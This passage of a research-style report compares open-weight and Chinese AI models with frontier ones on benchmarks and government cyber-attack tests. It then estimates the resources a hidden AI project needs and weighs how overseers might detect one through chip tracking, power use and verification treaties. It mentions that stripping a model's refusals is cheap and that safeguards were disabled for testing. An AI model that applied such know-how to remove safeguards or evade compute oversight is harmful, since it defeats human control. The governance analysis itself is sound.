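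Epoch's definition of a match is generous. Epoch repeatedly resamples the benchmark results to see how much the scores could vary by chance, and counts a follower as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the follower's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. With the index it used in October 2025, Epoch found an average lag of three months and a difference of about 7 points. A 2024 Epoch report, cited by Özcan and colleagues, gave a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

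Government testing has concentrated on hacking. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest called for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

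GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out whole attacks without help. An attack on one network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. AISI gives these results less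 weight than those from narrow tasks because it has far fewer networks to test on. It also did not optimise its set-up for the open models, so they may be slightly better than they looked.

The United States has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which measures ability more broadly. It uses a method from the marking of school exams, which estimates how good each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the model's chance of solving the task is

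$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so if V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggested a smaller gap, finding that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old model overall and a four-month-old one on cyber tasks.

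In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next large model. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) did not give a lag in months, but the gap in ability was large. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did not achieve it on any.

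K3, an open-weight model, reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. The network had no active defenders. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results from them.

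Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, measured the gap by task length instead. The research group METR estimates the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In September 2026 Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports. The best closed models were handling tasks that take a human expert 8 to 12 hours. That length was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means open models handle tasks a little over half as long. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

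The table leaves out the Kimi K3 test, which gave no lag. It adds two of Epoch AI's findings from autumn 2026, listed in its *Open-weight models*, and a Lyptus Research study that The Decoder covered.

| Tester | What the models had to do | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many public benchmarks | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 |
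| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Benchmarks in four fields | 6 overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 for GLM-5.2 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 cyber tasks | 5.7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR's tasks of varying length | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | 7 |
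| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, five months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's tests. The choice of tests probably explains most of the difference. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that developers had little or no chance to train on. On one of these, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On the other, which involves rewriting programs in a different language, the scores were 44% and 78%. The gap was much smaller on a well-known public test of graduate-level science, where V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%.

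Epoch has noticed the same pattern. It suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, and warns that its own figure may be too low as a result. CAISI's figure of eight months therefore seems a better guide to how V4 Pro would perform on unfamiliar work, although two private tests are limited evidence.

Easy tests can also hide a gap. GLM-5.2 and four other models, three of them American, all scored between 95% and 100% on CAISI's three mathematics contests. Scores this close to the maximum cannot show whether GLM-5.2 would keep up on harder problems.

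Small differences in score can also make followers seem closer to the frontier than they are. In July, Mozilla announced that the performance gap for open models had narrowed to 3%, but in September it estimated that they were still more than four months behind.

The measured gap also depends on which tests an index uses. On July 17, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3 at 57 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60. By mid-September it had switched to a different set of tests, and scored K3 at 44 and the newer Fable 5.1 at 53. Both the new Claude model and the new tests helped widen the gap from 3 points to 9, but their effects cannot be separated using the headline scores alone.

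A lag measured just after a strong open release will be short, because the lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, then drops suddenly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, traced this cycle back to 2023. On its combined score, Meta's Llama 2 had 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7, and open models did not close that gap until July 2024. By then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 against 95.5, but OpenAI had already announced o1.

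Epoch and Mozilla compare open models with closed ones, while CAISI compares the best Chinese models with the best American ones. The results are similar only because most leading open-weight models are Chinese. If Chinese companies kept more of their best models private, open-weight models would fall further behind even if those companies were doing as well as before.

Followers may lag more or less in cyber skills than in general ability. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did badly at hacking because Moonshot had trained it on answers from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. The American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of copying in this way, but Mozilla's report calls a similar charge by American security agencies "asserted, and unshown". The theory also fits GLM-5.2 poorly, since CAISI found that model closer to the frontier on cyber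 tasks than overall.

### The reports of nine months

Reports in late November 2026 said Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives this figure as a projection of what would happen if new defences against distillation held Chinese laboratories back further, but does not say who made the estimate or how. It also cites Epoch's figure of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as a gap in general intelligence, whereas Epoch's own summary is about cyber abilities.

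There are reasons to expect a longer lag. The American government tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Closed laboratories were also hiding more of their models' reasoning from imitators. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. That gap is much wider than in the summer, though changes to the index make it hard to say by how much.

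If the lag does reach nine months, its cause will matter more than its length. If the new controls caused the increase, then these laboratories had relied heavily on foreign chips and on answers from closed models, and a hidden project might rely on them too. If the lag grew because Western laboratories sped up, it would be much weaker evidence of what followers depend on.

### What forecasters expected

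Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that open models would soon fall much further behind. He argued that the leading laboratories were making nearly all the progress in algorithms and had stopped publishing it. This is the secrecy case in the cost table above, and it should have made the gap grow rapidly.

Measurements since then have not shown what Aschenbrenner predicted. Dickson noted in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (2025) that the prediction was not holding up well, and cited an Epoch estimate that followers were about one year behind. Epoch's later estimates were three months and then four. Aschenbrenner had a point about secrecy at the leading laboratories but underestimated the other ways followers could keep up. DeepSeek and its peers published their own methods and weights, and followers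 could learn from closed models' answers even when the methods behind those models stayed secret.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research speeds up until it produces superintelligence, expected the gap between the leading companies and the best open models to stay about the same. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he put the companies "a year or two" ahead and said that the scenario assumed no change, though people sometimes cite it as forecasting a widening gap. He added that open releases might slow further once AI became good at hacking, because governments would press companies to hold models back.

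The gap has been considerably shorter than that, at least on public benchmarks, and the pressure has not stopped open releases so far. According to Epoch, by October 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

A short lag might still leave open models far behind in ability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the scenario, replied under Dickson's post that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an explosive speed-up it would be long enough to make open models irrelevant. In the earlier formula, the lag stays the same while the frontier's monthly gain rises sharply. Dickson objected that if a model is dangerous in the hands of a leading laboratory in 2028, it should still be dangerous when anyone can download its equal in 2029. Kokotajlo answered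 that much stronger systems would by then be monitoring for misuse. Dickson is right that a weaker model does not become harmless just because a better one exists, so their disagreement depends on how well the stronger AI can protect people from the weaker one.

Some forecasters made the opposite mistake of expecting the lag to disappear. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, pointed out in *Prediction* that the lag on Artificial Analysis's index was shrinking steadily, and that extending the trend would put an open model level with the frontier on December 3, 2026. Dborin also combined 18 benchmarks and found a flat lag of just under five months. The flat trend turned out to be the better guide, given the 18-point gap on Artificial Analysis's index in late November. Mozilla's trends need the same caution. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles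 every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones within a year.

In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert expected closed models to leap ahead during 2026 in directions that open models were unlikely to follow. Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench fit this forecast well. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert still thought that open models would not keep up in every area, but found it very unclear where the balance between open and closed models would settle.

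### Unreleased models and long tasks

All these lags are measured from the dates when companies released or announced their models. Epoch points out that the leading laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for reasons of safety, competition or cost. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before release, a follower four months behind the public version is seven months behind the laboratory.

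The gap can look much wider when the comparison includes models with restricted access. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in the comparison, scored 41%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company initially gave only to selected organisations, scored 57%. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed Mythos Preview by 36 percentage points, almost twice the 20 points by which it trailed GPT-5.5.

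Followers also hold models back, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, so their own engineers may have better models than outsiders can download. A secret state programme might publish nothing, and then none of these figures would show how far it was behind or ahead.

Two models with similar scores on narrow tasks could also perform very differently on long ones, such as attacking a whole network. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and a single mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete the attack in 52% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete it in only 19%. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so this example exaggerates the difference.

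Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) offers another explanation in *Import AI 465*. He takes the larger gap on long tasks as a sign that open models are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. AISI says it cannot tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. Open models can do some long tasks, though. Clark also relays a Moonshot demonstration in which Kimi K3 spent 48 hours designing and checking a small computer chip by itself.

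A model's measured ability also depends on how much computing the testers allow. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. An attacker who uses more tokens than the testers did may get much more out of the same model, open or closed.

### The hardware needed to run the best open models

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few can run it. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up in Mozilla's report uses at least 64 AI chips. vLLM's developers recommend at least eight of Nvidia's powerful GB300 chips, and more for serving many users. The four-month lag in Mozilla's report assumes that the user pays for access to a model hosted by someone else.

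Followers who run models on their own machines are further behind. On the version of Artificial Analysis's index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla does not convert these gaps into months. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's performance within a year. That estimate also relied on benchmark scores, which tend to overstate small models' abilities.

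Renting is cheap by comparison. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But a hidden project that uses a hosted model reveals its requests to the host. It could instead rent bare machines and load the weights itself, as CAISI did when it downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers without contacting Z.ai. The cloud company would know that a customer was renting powerful chips, but not necessarily why.

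None of these studies measured a covert project, so any figure for one is an inference. The open-weight lag suggests an upper limit on how far behind such a project would have to be. With enough chips to run the largest open models, it can start four to eight months behind the public frontier without training anything. A criminal group with a single graphics card would be closer to a year behind.

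A project that only downloads models cannot get ahead of the companies that publish them. To get ahead, it would have to do its own training, which takes far more hardware. DeepSeek trained R1 on 32 times as many chips as its instructions specify for running the model.

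## How large a hidden AI project must be, and whether it could be detected

Premise 2 assumes that a hidden project can obtain the resources to use public materials. Those resources, including hardware, differ greatly depending on whether its developers aim to adapt a downloaded model, reproduce one that was at the frontier a year or two earlier, or overtake the leading laboratories.

### Three sizes of project

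A group that adapts a public model starts with finished weights and can train them further with free software, following the steps in papers such as DeepSeek's. It still needs suitable data and a few people who know how to train models. The work takes days or weeks. Turning DeepSeek's V3-Base into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

A project that reproduces a past frontier model has to do its own pre-training. A government might do this, even though good models are free to download, because it wants a model that no foreigner could have tampered with, or staff who have learned to build one. Published designs help the project avoid many failed approaches, and existing models can write and check some of its training data. It must still collect the rest of the data and find engineers who can keep a large number of chips working together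 for months. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3 (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*). To finish that much computation in two months, a project would need about 1,900 chips running day and night, plus whatever it used for trial runs.

Public materials spare a project only the research leading up to the frontier. To get beyond it, the project also needs methods that nobody has published, so it has to run experiments as well as the final training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can do this research.

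### What a later ban leaves in place

A project that starts after a ban on publishing can still use all the models, code and research already public, and misses only what laboratories would have released later. If the leading laboratories keep working without publishing, this public material falls further behind them every month, but if they stop work too, it stays about as close to the frontier as it was. It also becomes cheaper to use as chips improve. At the historical rate of improvement, repeating DeepSeek-V3's final training run would cost about $1 million after five years instead of $5.6 million, even if no new research were published.

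Chips can't be copied the way files can, so rules on chips can hold back even a project that has every public paper and model. This is why most proposals for controlling hidden projects focus on hardware.

### How much computing it takes to find new methods

If limits on chips also kept outsiders from discovering better methods, a hidden project would have only the publicly available ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how tight those limits would have to be. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. The study lists 36 advances in pre-training that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett calculated from the original paper how many operations its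 experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

Many of the advances needed little computing power. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the number later used to train R1. They ran on a single machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers now use as a unit for counting AI hardware. Nine of the 36 advances took a negligible number of operations, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and could be shown to work without a full training run. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

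Barnett then considered two strict caps on computing, one set at the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 and the other at eight H100s. Under either cap, about half of the 36 advances would still have been possible. Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

The true effect may be larger, because the catalogue leaves out failed experiments, much of the later work that confirmed each method on big models, all post-training (the stage that turned V3-Base into R1), and anything the closed laboratories have not published. But researchers under a cap would economise, so some of the half that the cap excludes might still have been possible. The computing that new methods need is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median advance would take around 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett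 thinks caps at that level might slow research.

Counting advances also treats them all as equally important, which they are not. Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, measured how much computing each method saves:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{\text{operations the old method needs}}{\text{operations the new method needs}}$$

The best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. A transformer that performed about as well took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about 23 times fewer. A comparison with another system gives a factor of about 50.

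They then separated methods that help models of every size from methods that help mainly large ones. On a small version of GPT-2, three of the methods that help at every size gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, did not help in training the small one. Josephson (2025), a co-author of the work, summarises it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and estimates that methods dependent on scale have produced perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

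The evidence for the 99% figure is limited. By Josephson's own account, nearly all the scale-dependent advances the team found were the transformer and its descendants, so the figure largely reflects one discovery. The team experimented only on small models and relied mostly on other people's papers to classify the biggest advances. Small gains also add up. Josephson quotes Amodei as saying that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, and ten of those multiply to about sixfold.

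Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied how AI might speed up its own development, objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments. He also pointed out that progress in methods has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A well-funded hidden project could run experiments of that size, but a criminal group probably couldn't.

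Barnett's and Josephson's results can be reconciled because the transformer took little computing to invent but needs a great deal to exploit fully. The published record already shows which older ideas work in large models, which saves a hidden project the expense of finding out. The project would still need many chips to benefit from those ideas, and more to test its own.

### DeepSeek's chip-hours and the limits of thrift

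DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of using good methods to get more from limited hardware. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek reported, to train Llama 3.1 405B on better chips, and that model performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or slightly worse. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from building models close to the frontier. They also mention that some people doubt DeepSeek's number and that the two companies used different data and chips, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how good DeepSeek's methods are.

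Even DeepSeek was held back by bans on advanced chips, according to its chief executive, who said that the company had never lacked money. One of the main features of its V3 model is that it uses only a few specialised parts of the network for each token. Sanderson and colleagues classify this design as a method that helps mainly at large scale. DeepSeek could benefit from it because it had thousands of chips, and a project with dozens would have gained much less.

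The total for one training run also leaves out the experiments before it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) notes that a laboratory with more computing power can test more ideas. Z.ai delayed releases in 2026, and Reuters attributed the delays to scarce chips. This suggests that hardware still limits even capable followers with access to everything public.

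### Whether small developers catch up in the end

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the advantage of big spenders will eventually shrink. The three researchers, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), start from a published formula for how a language model improves with computing:

$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. $C$ is the number of operations, adjusted for better methods. Extra computing cannot push the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in $C$ removes about 30% of the loss above that floor, so a leader already near it gains little from further increases.

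The paper compares a small developer, who always has $1,000 for training, with a leader whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year). With these numbers, the difference in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years the leader is spending roughly $336 million, and the difference has fallen to about 0.09.

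This result depends heavily on publication, because the small developer gets every new method as soon as the leader does. If leaders kept their methods secret and the small developer gained only from better chips, the difference under the same formula would be about 0.49 after ten years, more than five times as large. A complete ban on sharing methods could therefore greatly delay the convergence.

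Similar loss may not mean similar ability, either. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model holds for reinforcement learning and for training on AI-written data, which can teach a model skills that predicting human text does not. They also calculate that leaders keep their advantage longer on tasks that require several correct steps in a row. In their evidence from real models, the gap between the best models and those available at a fixed low price has narrowed. Their data on training budgets, which use model size as a stand-in, are inconclusive and may show the gap staying constant or growing.

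Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released figures on December 4, 2026 that strengthen those doubts. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pre-training loss of about 0.904 and its o3 had 0.902. But on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning had greatly improved the later model with almost no change in loss. A small developer could therefore nearly match the leader's loss and still have a much less capable model.

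MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the "meek models" paper for a general audience, concludes that limits on chips may not be enough, and that governments may also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research. That would follow if small developers catch up with the leaders, but the evidence doesn't settle whether they will. Access to chips could become a weaker barrier even while they lag behind, if a modest budget were one day enough to build something dangerous.

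### Why a compute threshold can miss capable models

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Lawmakers have used that number to decide which models to regulate, and Anthropic called it a starting point when supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. The company believes this would cover more of its own models than of its rivals', because it thinks it trains more efficiently, although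 it can't see their figures.

10²⁶ operations is 25 times what Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1. At DeepSeek's rate, that would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running for just over three months. A model well below the threshold would need proportionately fewer. This suggests that a secretive state could run a frontier project with fewer resources than many people assumed. But a hidden project with the same chips would not have Anthropic's unpublished methods, and the figure covers only training the models, not the earlier experiments. McCandlish also stressed that computing remains an important foundation of AI research.

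Regulators could measure something other than computing. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by their pre-training loss. Kaplan argued in the post, which was a reply to Pachocki, that regulators using a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.876, before the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from the newsletter thezvi, adds that losses are hard to compare because developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data. It also quotes a researcher at METR who thinks the measure is still much better than computing alone. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models and outside auditors who work inside the company.

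These alternatives require the developer to hand over its models or records, which a hidden project does not do. The amount of computing a project uses is a poor guide to what its models can do, but computing leaves physical traces that outsiders can look for.

### What overseers could observe

Chips are the best place to start, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced chip-making machines. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore follow new chips from production to installation. Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap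 and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Large data centres also use a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. This power turns into heat, so large sites need cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Overseers can also compare building permits, company documents and electricity use, since a site that looks ordinary in one record may stand out in another.

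Investigators can also learn about a hidden project from people, by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and noticing when specialists change jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds that news reports and social media posts can reveal construction work, which inspectors could follow up with a visit. A project trying to go beyond the frontier is easier to detect through people than one that adapts a public model, because it has to recruit from a small group whose colleagues would notice their absence.

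Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing is the weakest part of any agreement. A very large site would be difficult to conceal, but coverage has gaps, especially for smaller sites and deliberately hidden work. The problem gets worse over time because each advance in efficiency reduces the number of chips a given model needs. Published research can therefore make a hidden project harder to find as well as cheaper to run.

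Overseers would also want to know what a declared data centre is doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, examines how rival states could check this without seeing each other's secrets. Under its main proposal, the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the contents of a record of its work without revealing them. The operator later submits the record to a neutral data centre that both states have built and inspected, where neither can read the other's data. A program there confirms that the record matches the string, tests whether the work followed the rules, and releases only the result.

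The Oxford team judges that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that methods improve quickly and that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. The alternative is new equipment in the data centre's network, which might take as little as several months to design and install but needs more research first. The team adds that none of this will happen unless governments want it.

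Commitments from declared data centres prove nothing about undeclared sites. For undeclared sites, the Oxford team relies on satellites and intelligence services, which a state can use without the other side's consent. A government that has signed an agreement is easier to check, because inspectors can compare its declarations with chip sales and electricity use. But a criminal group fine-tuning a downloaded model on a few chips gives overseers almost nothing to observe.

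### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed plan for closing these gaps comes from MIRI. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would stop development towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in monitored facilities. Governments would have to locate existing chips and track new ones, and inspectors would initially have continuous physical access.

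The treaty's ban on large runs is strict enough to forbid anyone to train another model on the scale of R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, although people could go on using R1 itself. The limit of 16 chips supports the ban, because 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations.

Those five years would shrink if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. After three years it would have fallen 27-fold, and the same 16 chips could do the equivalent work in about ten weeks. At the newer estimate of sixfold a year, they would need just over a week. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as chips. Half of the advances in Barnett's catalogue, also from MIRI, would have been possible with only eight H100s, which supports the same conclusion.

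*Article VIII*, the research section of MIRI's draft treaty text, covers improvements to the methods behind frontier models, training methods for scattered or consumer hardware, forms of AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips and ways of manufacturing them. An international body would classify this research as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues say there would be exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

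Some critics think the limits on chips go too far, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and a limit of 16 chips would probably bring many universities and ordinary companies under inspection. Scher and colleagues reply that uncertainty is a reason for caution, since a limit that is too high could be disastrous. They accept that a government could abuse central control of AI hardware, but think that unrestricted development carries a greater risk of concentrating power. Other critics think the limits are too weak, because a country could leave the treaty and quickly use its existing chips in forbidden ways. MIRI's response relies on verification and on other governments acting in time, which is perhaps the most optimistic part of the plan.

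Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, whatever their share of the total. This answers another objection, that old chips are hardly worth finding when new production will soon outnumber them. The argument seems right, because a hidden project needs only enough hardware for its own purpose.

The limits on research are even more controversial. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but point to precedents in nuclear and chemical weapons. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone produced it. It remains unsettled whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could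 rule.

Article VIII is also worded very broadly. It applies to methods that make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, so it could stop someone from publishing a cheaper way to run a harmless model or a model that defenders depend on. Enforcement would be difficult because developing a method doesn't require a factory. MIRI hopes that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work will be enough, since few people can do the research. That hope is less reasonable now than it was in 2025. McCandlish says that AI has begun to do research on algorithms, and a project that can replace specialists with AI agents has fewer people for investigators to interview.

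Even perfect enforcement would come too late to stop a project that only needs to adapt a model it has already downloaded. The research ban would do more to hold back a project aimed at going beyond the frontier, which would also be the most likely to need enough chips to be noticed.

### The missing case

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large secret AI facilities run by states probably did not exist, but warned that this could change as governments recognised what was at stake. Researchers have no well-documented covert frontier project to study, so they base their estimates of chips and spending on companies that work in the open, such as DeepSeek and Meta. A covert project might need more of both because secrecy is inefficient, or less because it can copy what those companies learned. The evidence on detection is similarly biased because researchers have tested their methods mostly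 on data centres whose owners were not trying to hide them.

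## How defensive AI works, and how much time and advantage it needs

The time a hidden project takes to become dangerous helps only if defenders use it. Under Premise 4, defenders must also have better AI than the project has. The people who guard vulnerable systems must be able to use that AI, and they need time to act on the results. Most of the evidence on these three requirements comes from computer security.

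### How a flaw gets fixed

When a defender's model finds a flaw in a program that many hospitals use, the hospitals are not yet any safer. Someone still has to confirm that the flaw is real and serious, then report it to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code.

The maintainers write, test and release a correction, called a patch. The hospitals are still exposed, and in one respect worse off, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and see which lines changed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, so maintainers have to release fixes faster.

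A hospital remains exposed to a software flaw until it installs the patch. If finding the flaw takes a month, confirming and patching it takes six weeks, and getting the patch onto every hospital's machines takes a year, a model that finds the flaw in a day cuts the total from fourteen and a half months to about thirteen and a half. Installation can take only days for a browser that updates itself, while some industrial equipment goes years without an update.

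### Project Glasswing

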